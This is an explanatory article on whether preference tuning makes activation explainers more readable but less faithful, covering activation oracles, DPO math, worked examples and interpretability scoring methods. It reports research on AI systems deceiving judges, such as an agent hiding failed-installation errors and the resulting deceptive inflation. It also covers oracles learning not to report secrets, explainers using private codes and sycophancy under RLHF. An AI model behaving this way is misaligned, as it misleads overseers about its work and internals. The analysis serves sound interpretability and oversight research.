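# Does preference tuning make activation explainers more readable but less faithful?

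## Activation explainers, preference tuning and the difference between readable and faithful

An activation explainer is a language model that describes the internal state of another language model, called the target model, in ordinary words. It takes in an activation, which is the vector of numbers the target model computes at one layer for one token of text, and outputs a description of that vector or an answer to a question about it. Researchers build activation explainers because an activation can hold information that never appears in the target model's output, and a person can learn little from reading several thousand raw numbers.

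Preference tuning is a family of training methods in which a person or another model compares sampled outputs, and training then makes the favoured kind more likely. Developers commonly use it to turn language models into chatbots. If they use it on an activation explainer, a judge comparing two explanations can tell which is clearer and more confident, but usually can't tell which one matches the activation. Training on such judgements might make explanations more readable without making them more accurate, or might make them less accurate.

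### How an explainer takes in an activation

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. A series of layers then updates each vector, partly with information from earlier tokens. By the middle layers, the vector for a full stop can contain a lot of information about the sentence before it. An activation is the vector for one token, recorded at a particular layer.

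The explainer needs a slot to put them in. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that gives the layer number, then a row of placeholder tokens (plain question marks), then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the explainer's second layer, they add one activation to the vector at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

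$v$ is the activation from the target model, and $h$ is the explainer's own vector at the placeholder. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, keeping its direction, and adds it to $h$. The explainer then writes its answer token by token, as any language model does, so the answer is in fluent English whether or not the placeholder contains anything useful.

### From prompted descriptions to activation oracles

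The early systems in this line worked from text and did not take activations directly as input. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the text excerpts on which a single GPT-2 neuron fired most strongly, annotated with firing strengths, and prompted it to describe what made the neuron fire. GPT-4 had no special training for this task. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons.

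Patchscopes, a 2024 method, puts the vector itself into a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The experimenter replaces the vector at the question mark with the activation under study and reads what the model writes next. Again, nobody trains the model for this, and the inserted vector can push it into states unlike any from its training, which makes the description worse.

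In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model for the task instead. In one example, they put an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" They captured the target model's activations on this prompt, patched them into a copy of the same model, and added the question "How will the assistant speak?" Training raised the probability of the answer "Like a pirate". Sometimes they withheld the activations over the instruction and supplied only those over the question about the sky, since the copy could otherwise answer by reading the instruction's tokens. The 2026 version used 16,732 examples, for which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the questions and answers. The "correct" answer is therefore a fact about the prompt that the researchers expected the activations to carry, but nobody checked it against the activations.

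Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training data and called the resulting models activation oracles. Their oracles train on three kinds of task:

- the LatentQA questions about a model's instructions
- seven existing classification datasets, recast as yes/no questions
- prediction of up to 20 tokens of text before or after the activations

The total is about a million examples. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) count around 600,000 of these as text prediction in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

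All of this training is supervised. The oracle learns to reproduce an existing answer, and nobody compares two answers. Karvonen and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as a possible future step. Supervised data can still teach bad habits. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that many LatentQA questions concern details that are hard to retrieve from an activation, which may encourage guessing. Their replacement dataset splits a target model's written reasoning in two, and the oracle must answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. Changing the dataset alone raised the score on their test suite from 0.244 to 0.310 (chance is zero), and their full recipe reached 0.435.

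Other explainers use different training signals. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) describes a system that compresses activations into a short list of concepts and learns by predicting later text from them. A natural language autoencoder learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning starts with a model that can already do the task passably. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. For an explainer, the input $x$ would be an activation and a question. The model samples two explanations, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judge picks one.

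After many such comparisons, developers fit a reward model: a network $r(x,y)$ that outputs a single number for each explanation. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ depends only on the gap in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of one point means that the judge prefers $y_1$ about 73% of the time.

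Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to earn more reward, minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the KL term measures how much their output probabilities differ. The KL penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those the judges saw. The penalty also stops the model from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

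Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The best possible solution to the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The tuned model is the starting model with every explanation's probability scaled up or down by its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an explanation that earns 0.1 more than its rival gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability, and one that earns 0.5 more gains a factor of about 148. Small, steady biases in a judge can therefore turn into large changes in behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues solve this formula for the reward and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the DPO loss:

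$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the explanation the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the one it rejected, and the ratio $\rho(y)$ is an explanation's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. Training raises $\rho(y_w)$ relative to $\rho(y_l)$. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss (again with $\beta = 0.1$) falls only to about 0.63, so a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from the frozen copy. The update is largest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Because only the relative change counts, the loss can fall even while the preferred explanation becomes less probable, provided the rejected one's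 probability falls by a larger factor.

Best-of-N selection is a cruder method that doesn't change the explainer's weights. The explainer writes N explanations, a judge or reward model scores them, and the user gets the top-scoring one. A biased judge does harm here too, but it can only choose among explanations the explainer already writes.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to an activation explainer in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained a model to reconstruct a source text from a single activation, sampled eight reconstructions per activation, and built preference pairs from them for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. A language model with access to the source text judged whether each reconstruction supported correct answers to questions about the source, and the reward also counted matching names and numbers. They ran up to six rounds, each using the previous checkpoint as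 the reference model, so the drift penalty never measured the full distance from the original model.

### Readable, plausible, faithful

Readability is how easily a person can follow an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two other qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An activation explainer's text is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the activation encodes or what the target model computes.

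A case from Jakkli and colleagues shows how the three can differ. Their target model was solving a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. It had just reached the answer 20 and was about to reconsider whether the frying lasted three minutes or four. They asked the oracle which alternatives the model was considering. The first row of the table is the oracle's answer. The other two are invented, and for the last we suppose that experiments on the target model have confirmed every fragment.

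| Explanation | Readable? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens" | Yes | No | Almost certainly not |
| "Cardinality binding undergoes late-stage reassignment under quantifier pressure" | No | Yes, to a reader who defers to jargon | No |
| "20 / min 3? 4? / recheck / pan" | No | No | Yes |

How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader's evidence as well as on the explanation itself. The first row is implausible only to somebody who has seen the puzzle, and a reader who hasn't would find nothing in it to doubt.

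Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a substitute measure. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words in the input whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg are most worried about explanations that convince people without being faithful, for example when a judge relies on one to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

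Jacovi and Goldberg's rule is a little too strict for activation explainers. An experimenter who has trained a secret word into a model has good reason to expect the word in its activations, and can therefore mark an explainer's answer right or wrong. But such cases are specially built, and a typical judge comparing two explanations has no such knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation in words simplifies and will fail somewhere. This recommendation does suit activation explainers, and one explanation can be called less faithful than another only if faithfulness has degrees.

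Explanations also lose faithfulness in two ways, by being too vague or by stating something false. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states the date and host of the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards. An explainer might write only that an award ceremony was held, which is true but nearly uninformative, or it might fluently name the wrong host. Jakkli and colleagues found both faults in practice. Across 77 probes of 33 reasoning transcripts, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were generic enough to fit almost any problem. A measure that counts only false statements will score such vague answers too well, so Bauer and colleagues score vagueness and hallucination separately. They saw hallucinations rise at first when new training data made the answers more specific, because specific claims are easier to show to be false.

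### What an explanation can be true of

Suppose an explainer outputs "this is about a pirate". This could be true in three senses. The target model's input text might be about a pirate, the activation might encode something about pirates, or the activation might have a pirate component whose removal would change what the target model generates next. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

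Truth about the input text is the easiest kind to achieve. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a standard test for these systems, with questions such as which currency a country uses, to a plain language model that was given the text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA-trained explainer, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. High scores on that test therefore can't show that an explainer reads anything beyond the input. An explainer can score well through text inversion, recovering the nearby words from the activation and answering from those. It can also answer from its own general knowledge, and Li and colleagues found that when explainers had knowledge the target model lacked, they fabricated answers from it.

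One way to test whether an explanation is true of the activation is to hold the text fixed and change the internal state. Jakkli and colleagues gave a target model either a complete maths problem or one with a fact missing, then forced it to produce identical words at the point of measurement. The oracle's answer about whether information was missing was the same in 53 of 54 cases, so it was probably relying on the words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a different kind of explainer. Three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word, processed the same text, and the explainer produced three different answers, which text inversion can't explain. The two results are compatible, since fine-tuning a secret into a model probably changes its activations much more than a missing fact in a puzzle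 does. But the second result shows that an explanation can be true of an activation and appear nowhere in the input, and a judge who checks only against the input would wrongly mark it as made up.

An explainer's failure to mention something is also hard to interpret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word. In the clearest condition, an ordinary oracle recovered the word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a model hiding that word did so 35% of the time. Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had received the information but learned not to report it.

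A subtler problem is that a clever reader can infer more from an activation than it contains. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work describes a hypothetical target model that has picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could put the clues together itself and report "Irish", which would be correct about the user but wrong about what the model had concluded.

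Truth about effects is the most demanding of the three, and the closest to what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by a reasoning process. Barez and colleagues stress that methods of this kind mostly reveal what one can decode from an activation, which later layers may never use. Researchers can test for truth about effects only by intervening, which means changing the activation along the lines of the explanation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a score for explanations based on the effects of intervening on a feature, and it accounts for features that earlier scores miss.

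### Three questions in place of one

Whether preference tuning makes activation explainers more readable but less faithful is really three questions, and they need different evidence.

Does tuning raise readability? Readers can answer this directly, by comparing explanations from the same explainer before and after tuning.

Testing whether preference tuning lowers faithfulness requires measurements that involve the target model's activations or outputs, because readers' opinions can't establish faithfulness. These measurements are needed both before and after tuning. Activation oracles are vague and hallucinate with supervised training alone, so finding those faults in a tuned explainer doesn't show that tuning caused them.

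The answer may depend on what evidence the judge has. A text-only reward comes from a person or model that reads the explanation but has no evidence about the activation. A behavioural reward comes from testing the explanation against the target model. The DPO procedure is the same in both cases, and only the choice of winner in each pair differs. The judge that Zhao and colleagues used falls between the two, since it could check each reconstruction against the source text but had no access to the activation.

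## Why a reward based on the text alone could lower faithfulness

A judge who sees only the explanation gives the same text the same rating whichever activation it describes. For example, "this is about a pirate" gets the same rating for an activation that encodes tax law as for one that encodes pirates. The worry that preference tuning could lower faithfulness follows from this and the formula for the model that tuning produces.

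### What tuning does with a text-only rating

With a drift penalty, the best possible explainer $\pi^*$ is the starting explainer with each explanation's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the training objective shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

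Training can't change $Z(x)$, and the last KL term is zero when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets $\pi^*$ as the result of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Now let the reward depend only on the text, so that $r(x,y) = r(y)$, and compare two explanations of one activation:

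$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The activation appears only in the first factor, which comes from the starting explainer. The second factor is identical for every activation, so in Bayesian terms the judge's "evidence" contains no information about what is being explained. The tuned explainer still responds to the activation, but the second factor also pushes it toward the same highly rated texts every time, and this push gets stronger as $\beta$ shrinks. As Korbak and colleagues point out, with no drift penalty the explainer would collapse onto the top-rated text. Under a text-only reward, that text would be the same for every activation.

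*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about judges who see only part of what an AI agent did. In one example, an agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation, and a judge who is too trusting will prefer the clean log. Tuning on such feedback maximises how good the behaviour looks, given the judge's beliefs about what they can't see. If the tuned policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the judge, then the tuned policy must make the judge overestimate it more often (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real performance to avoid being underestimated (overjustification), or both. The result extends to DPO.

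An activation explainer fits this setup fairly well if we treat the activation as the hidden part. Deceptive inflation would be a vivid detail with no basis in the activation. Overjustification might be an explanation that is mostly reassuring background and leaves out a finding.

### A worked example

Suppose an explainer has three candidate descriptions of one activation. It initially assigns probability 0.5 to a description that is true but general, 0.3 to one that is specific, vivid and false, and 0.2 to one that is true but garbled. A judge who sees only the text rates them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 respectively, and $\beta$ is 0.2. All these numbers are invented.

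We multiply the three probabilities by $e^{3} \approx 20.1$, $e^{4.5} \approx 90.0$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, which gives 10.04, 27.01 and 0.54. We then divide each by their total, 37.59. The second row of the table shows the result, and the last two rows show the results for other rewards.

| Reward | True, general | False, vivid | True, garbled | Total true | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
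| None (starting explainer) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Judge's rating | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Judge's rating, plus 0.5 if true | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 if true, ignoring the rating | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Tuning on the rating alone cuts the share of true descriptions from 0.70 to about 0.28, while the mean rating rises from 0.61 to about 0.81. A developer who saw only the ratings would conclude that training had gone well. Adding 0.5 to the reward of true descriptions raises the true share to about 0.83 and leaves the mean rating near 0.63.

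The size of the damage depends heavily on $\beta$. With the judge's rating as the reward, the true share falls only to 0.61 at $\beta = 1$, but to 0.08 at $\beta = 0.1$. (The ratings have no natural scale, so a $\beta$ from this example means nothing for a real training run.)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's false belief, but their result holds for any trait that an output either has or lacks. If the trait is being true, and $p$ is the true share at the start, then

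$$\text{change in true share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}\big)$$

where $m_{\text{true}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting explainer's true descriptions, and $m_{\text{false}}$ is the same average over its false ones. In the example these are 15.1 and 90.0, so the change is $0.21 \times (15.1 - 90.0)/37.59 \approx -0.42$.

The effect also depends on the factor $p(1-p)$, which is small when an explainer is almost always right. Tuning then has few false descriptions to promote. If the explainer initially gave the true, general description a probability of 0.99 and the vivid false one 0.01, the same ratings would lower the true description's probability only to about 0.96. But activation oracles hallucinate too often for this to limit the harm much.

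All of this describes an ideal optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that real reward models learn from finite data and that real training only approximates the formula, either of which could change the effect.

### When the argument fails

By the same formula, tuning on text alone does no harm whenever $m_{\text{true}}$ is at least as large as $m_{\text{false}}$, which roughly means that the ratings have to correlate with truth. If the vivid description in the example had been true and the garbled one false, the same three ratings would have raised the true share from 0.80 to about 0.99.

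Ratings of the text could correlate with truth because some errors are visible in the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) quotes a natural language autoencoder's explanation for a sentence that gives the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The explanation offers "Kristopher Ellis", then a last name of "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". A judge can tell that these can't all be right without seeing the activation. Penalizing contradictions will remove some false claims, but an explainer could also avoid the penalty by picking one wrong name and repeating it.

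Even if a reward favors true descriptions on average, tuning on it can make fewer descriptions true. When the drift penalty is strong, the direction of change depends on whether true or false descriptions have the higher mean reward. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives most of the weight to the best-rated texts, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few of these can reverse the direction. Suppose an explainer is right 70% of the time and every true description gets a reward of 0.6. Of the false ones, 90% get 0.3 and the other 10% get 0.95. True descriptions have the higher mean reward, and at $\beta = 0.2$ their share rises to 75%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it falls to 41%, because the few false descriptions rated 0.95 get most of the weight.

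Some evidence exists on how often rewards favour truth, although it comes from chatbots. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so the reward favoured truth for most of these questions. I expect rewards to favour truth less often for activation explainers, since a reward model may have learned the answer to a trivia question but has no comparable information about what an activation encodes.

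Faithfulness also need not fall if the starting explainer has room to improve in both truth and readability. In the third row of the table, truth and the mean rating both rise, because the starting explainer gave 0.2 of its probability to a garbled description and tuning can move that probability to the clear, true one. An early round of tuning could therefore make an explainer that produces garbled descriptions more readable without making it less faithful. The smallest truth bonus that keeps the true share from falling is about 0.36, which follows from a correction that Shapira and colleagues derive for sycophancy. With that bonus, the true share stays at 0.70 and the mean rating still rises to 0.68. But somebody has to detect which descriptions are true to award the bonus, and a text-only judge can't do that reliably.

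The argument also fails if judges can test what an explanation predicts. If they reward correct predictions, the reward depends on the target model's behaviour and not on the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, in which people try to predict a model's output from an input and an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats helping users to predict a model's behaviour as a stronger standard than resembling an explanation a person would give. Convincing explanations can fail this test. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, reports that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often left people with a wrong picture of how the model would behave on other inputs.

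A judge with no access to the target model could in principle compensate by knowing the explainer's habits, for example by marking down vivid details if this explainer usually gets them wrong. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between how good an output looks to the judge and how good it is disappears when the judge knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. Such knowledge is especially hard to maintain during tuning, because the explainer's habits keep changing. They suggest letting judges query the model about what they can't see. For an activation explainer this is partly circular, because the explainer's purpose is to answer questions about a model's hidden state.

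### Rewarding faithfulness alone

Dropping the judge's rating creates the opposite problem. In the last row of the table, 97% of descriptions are true, but the garbled one's share has grown from 0.20 to 0.28 and the mean rating has fallen to 0.50. Both true descriptions earn the same reward, so tuning keeps them in their original 5:2 ratio instead of favoring the clearer one.

A reconstruction score is an automatic measure of faithfulness, but even a high one cannot guarantee that an explanation's words mean what a reader takes them to mean. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that consistently relabelling an autoencoder's explanations leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, provided that its second model, the reconstructor, undoes the relabelling. For example, if an autoencoder swapped the words "lawyer" and "pirate" in its explanations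 and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but a person reading the explanations would mistake each for the other.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such private codes in small synthetic systems, where the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Denamganaï examined two released autoencoders and found signs of a private convention in one but not the other.

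An older example comes from text classifiers that highlight words to explain their decisions. One component chooses what to highlight, and a second classifies the text from the highlights alone. Researchers had regarded the highlights as faithful by construction, since the second component receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the first component could make the decision itself and encode it in the highlights, for example by highlighting commas for one class and full stops for another. They call this a Trojan explanation. To test for it, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlights. On a news dataset where chance was 25%, it predicted the systems' decisions 35% to 42% of the time. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, although this doesn't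 prove that the second component used it.

Autoencoders keep writing recognisable English mostly because of their starting point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the explainer first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude, and a KL penalty then keeps it close to that style. Lek and colleagues note that the reconstruction reward doesn't directly require claims to be supported by the input or clearly expressed, and they found that writing defects increased during training. The KL penalty therefore protects readability under a reconstruction reward, but when the reward depends only on the text, it instead protects whatever faithfulness the explainer started with.

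### Should explanations aim to convince?

The argument so far treats lost faithfulness as a side effect that better rewards might avoid, but some researchers object to the aim of optimising explanations to please people. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warned that a developer who optimises explanations "to placate subjective demands" might produce misleading but plausible ones, deliberately or not.

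Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. A short decision tree that approximates a complicated model is persuasive in this sense, so the label isn't always a criticism. She worries about choosing methods by human ratings, because people trust explanations that match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, past some point an explanation gets higher ratings for agreeing with the user's mistake, even as it becomes less faithful. Researchers then publish the methods that score best and others copy them, which is similar to best-of-N selection, but slower and across a whole field.

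A reward based on the text alone could lower faithfulness most when the model does something surprising, which is also when an activation explainer would be most useful. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that plausibility metrics compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model, whose true mechanism may be very different from what people expect. A judge who rewards plausibility will therefore tend to reject a true report of a secret word.

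In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg raise an ethical objection. They argue that persuasion may be an explainer's goal, but the person receiving the explanation wants to understand how the model reached its decision. That person gains nothing from being persuaded that the decision was correct, even when it was. When the model is wrong, a system built to be plausible makes an innocent mistake more like a lie. Readers who understand the model's steps can decide for themselves whether those steps are plausible.

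I think this argument works against rewarding plausibility but not against rewarding readability, since a clear sentence can describe a bizarre mechanism. The same paper argues that faithfulness alone is insufficient, because a Trojan explanation can be faithful and still mislead everyone who reads it, and that an explanation's actual workings should match what people take it to mean. Rewarding only readability is difficult in practice because a judge choosing between two texts gives one overall verdict, which mixes a preference for clear writing with a preference for the expected answer.

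Despite all these objections, readability matters, because people can't learn from an explanation they can't understand. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and asked for concrete examples and explanations tied to the care setting they worked in. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, likewise argue that a faithful explanation may be too technical or opaque to support any decision. Their argument concerns models that explain their own answers, but it applies at least as strongly to descriptions of activations. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Readability is therefore a reason to choose the more readable of two faithful explanations, but it doesn't justify a reward that can't measure whether either is faithful.

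Herman proposes explaining a model in two steps. The first produces the most faithful description available, which researchers can score against the model without human ratings, and the second adapts it to the reader. For example, one might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) takes up her warning that human ratings favour simple descriptions, and recommends judging a method along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete. For a tuned explainer, this would mean measuring readability and faithfulness at several values of $\beta$, since a single checkpoint reveals little about the tradeoff between them.

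Separating the steps doesn't remove the risk, however. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models asked to put faithful technical explanations into plain words can over-interpret them, leave things out or invent causal claims. They recommend checking the text after rewriting. For an activation explainer, the final text also has to be tested against the target model, because checking the first draft won't catch errors that the rewriting adds.

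## How explanations are scored by machines and by people

To test an explanation against the target model, researchers treat it as a prediction. If a feature responds to pirates, it should fire on passages about pirates and stay silent on most others, and amplifying it may make the model write about pirates. Several automated scores check predictions like these, and a developer could use any of them as a behavioural reward. Researchers designed most of them for neurons and SAE features, which fire on many different texts. An activation oracle describes activations from a single text, so only some of this work carries over to it. (Natural language autoencoders have their own reconstruction score, the fraction of variance explained, or FVE.)

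### Predicting when a feature fires

EleutherAI, a research group that published open-source scoring tools in 2024, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every case in which the feature fires, so its recall is perfect, but it also covers bus stops and stop signs, so its precision is low. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Its precision is perfect, but it misses every "won't stop".

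Simulation scoring is the oldest of these automated scores. OpenAI introduced it in 2023 with its GPT-2 neuron descriptions. A language model called the simulator reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that reached 0.8.

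Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator makes a prediction for every token. Detection takes less. A scoring model reads the description and some whole passages, then predicts which of them the feature fires on. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 passages where it fires, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 20 random passages where it doesn't.

In fuzzing, the experimenter marks some words in each passage. In some passages these are the words that make the feature fire, and in others they are chosen at random. The scoring model then decides whether the marks are correct.

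In generation scoring, a model writes new passages from a feature's description, and the score, called generative accuracy, is the share of those passages on which the feature fires. EleutherAI asked for ten passages per description for 300 features and found that many descriptions didn't produce passages that made the feature fire. Either the descriptions left out necessary context or the model writing the passages wasn't good enough.

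*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) uses a pass-or-fail version called the input-based evaluation. A model writes five sentences that should make the feature fire and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the first five have a higher average activation, counting only the strongest token in each sentence.

The table below applies these scores to three descriptions of the "stop" feature, using an invented sample. The sample has 20 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fires once, after "don't" in half of them and after "won't" in the other half, and 20 random passages, one of which mentions a bus stop. The scoring model follows each description literally. When it writes its own sentences about "stop", one in ten contains "don't stop" or "won't stop". Detection and fuzzing scores average the accuracy on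 positive and negative examples, so 50% is chance.

| Score | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (correlation) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Detection against random passages | 97.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Detection against other passages with "stop" | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Fuzzing | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Generation | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Input score (chance of passing) | 41% | 100% | 100% |

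Simulation, fuzzing and ordinary detection all give the overly broad description a higher score than the overly narrow one. Random passages rarely contain "stop", so they rarely expose the broad description's mistake. When all the passages contain "stop", the broad description does no better than chance. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* suggests finding such hard cases by taking passages from similar features, and notes that many existing descriptions can't tell similar features apart.

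Generation scoring has the opposite weakness, giving the narrow description full marks because nobody checks "won't stop". The input score is the most lenient, since one lucky sentence out of five is enough to pass. An explainer would therefore tend to learn broad themes if trained on simulation scores and a single safe trigger if trained on generation scores.

Scoring methods disagree on real features too. One feature in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Its description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", identified the right words but conveyed little about the contexts in which they activated the feature. A feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to guess which part of each address activated the feature.

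None of these scores measures readability, and a clear explanation can score higher or lower than a clumsy one. The same researchers had a model describe a feature from the passages that activated it most strongly. The model wrote a tidy definition of a buffer as something that separates or protects, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description written from a wider range of passages was a clumsy list that ran from buffer zones to *Buffy*, the television series, but it scored 0.95 and 0.93. A judge who saw only the two texts would probably have preferred the tidy one. For another feature, a clear description about food and leftovers scored 0.89 on both measures, while a muddled one about prepositions scored close to chance.

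### Predicting what a feature does

All of these scores concern the text that makes a feature fire and leave out the feature's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would get a perfect simulation score in both cases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues add an output-based evaluation to cover this. They give the target model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and hold the feature at a high value while the model continues each one. Repeating this at four strengths produces 12 short texts. They do the same for two other features chosen at random, then give a judge model the description and all three sets of texts. The description passes if the judge matches it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time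 by guessing.

If amplifying the "stop" feature made the model write about perseverance, the description "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" could fail the output score despite perfect scores on all the others. In a real case from the paper, a feature fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature represents war in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

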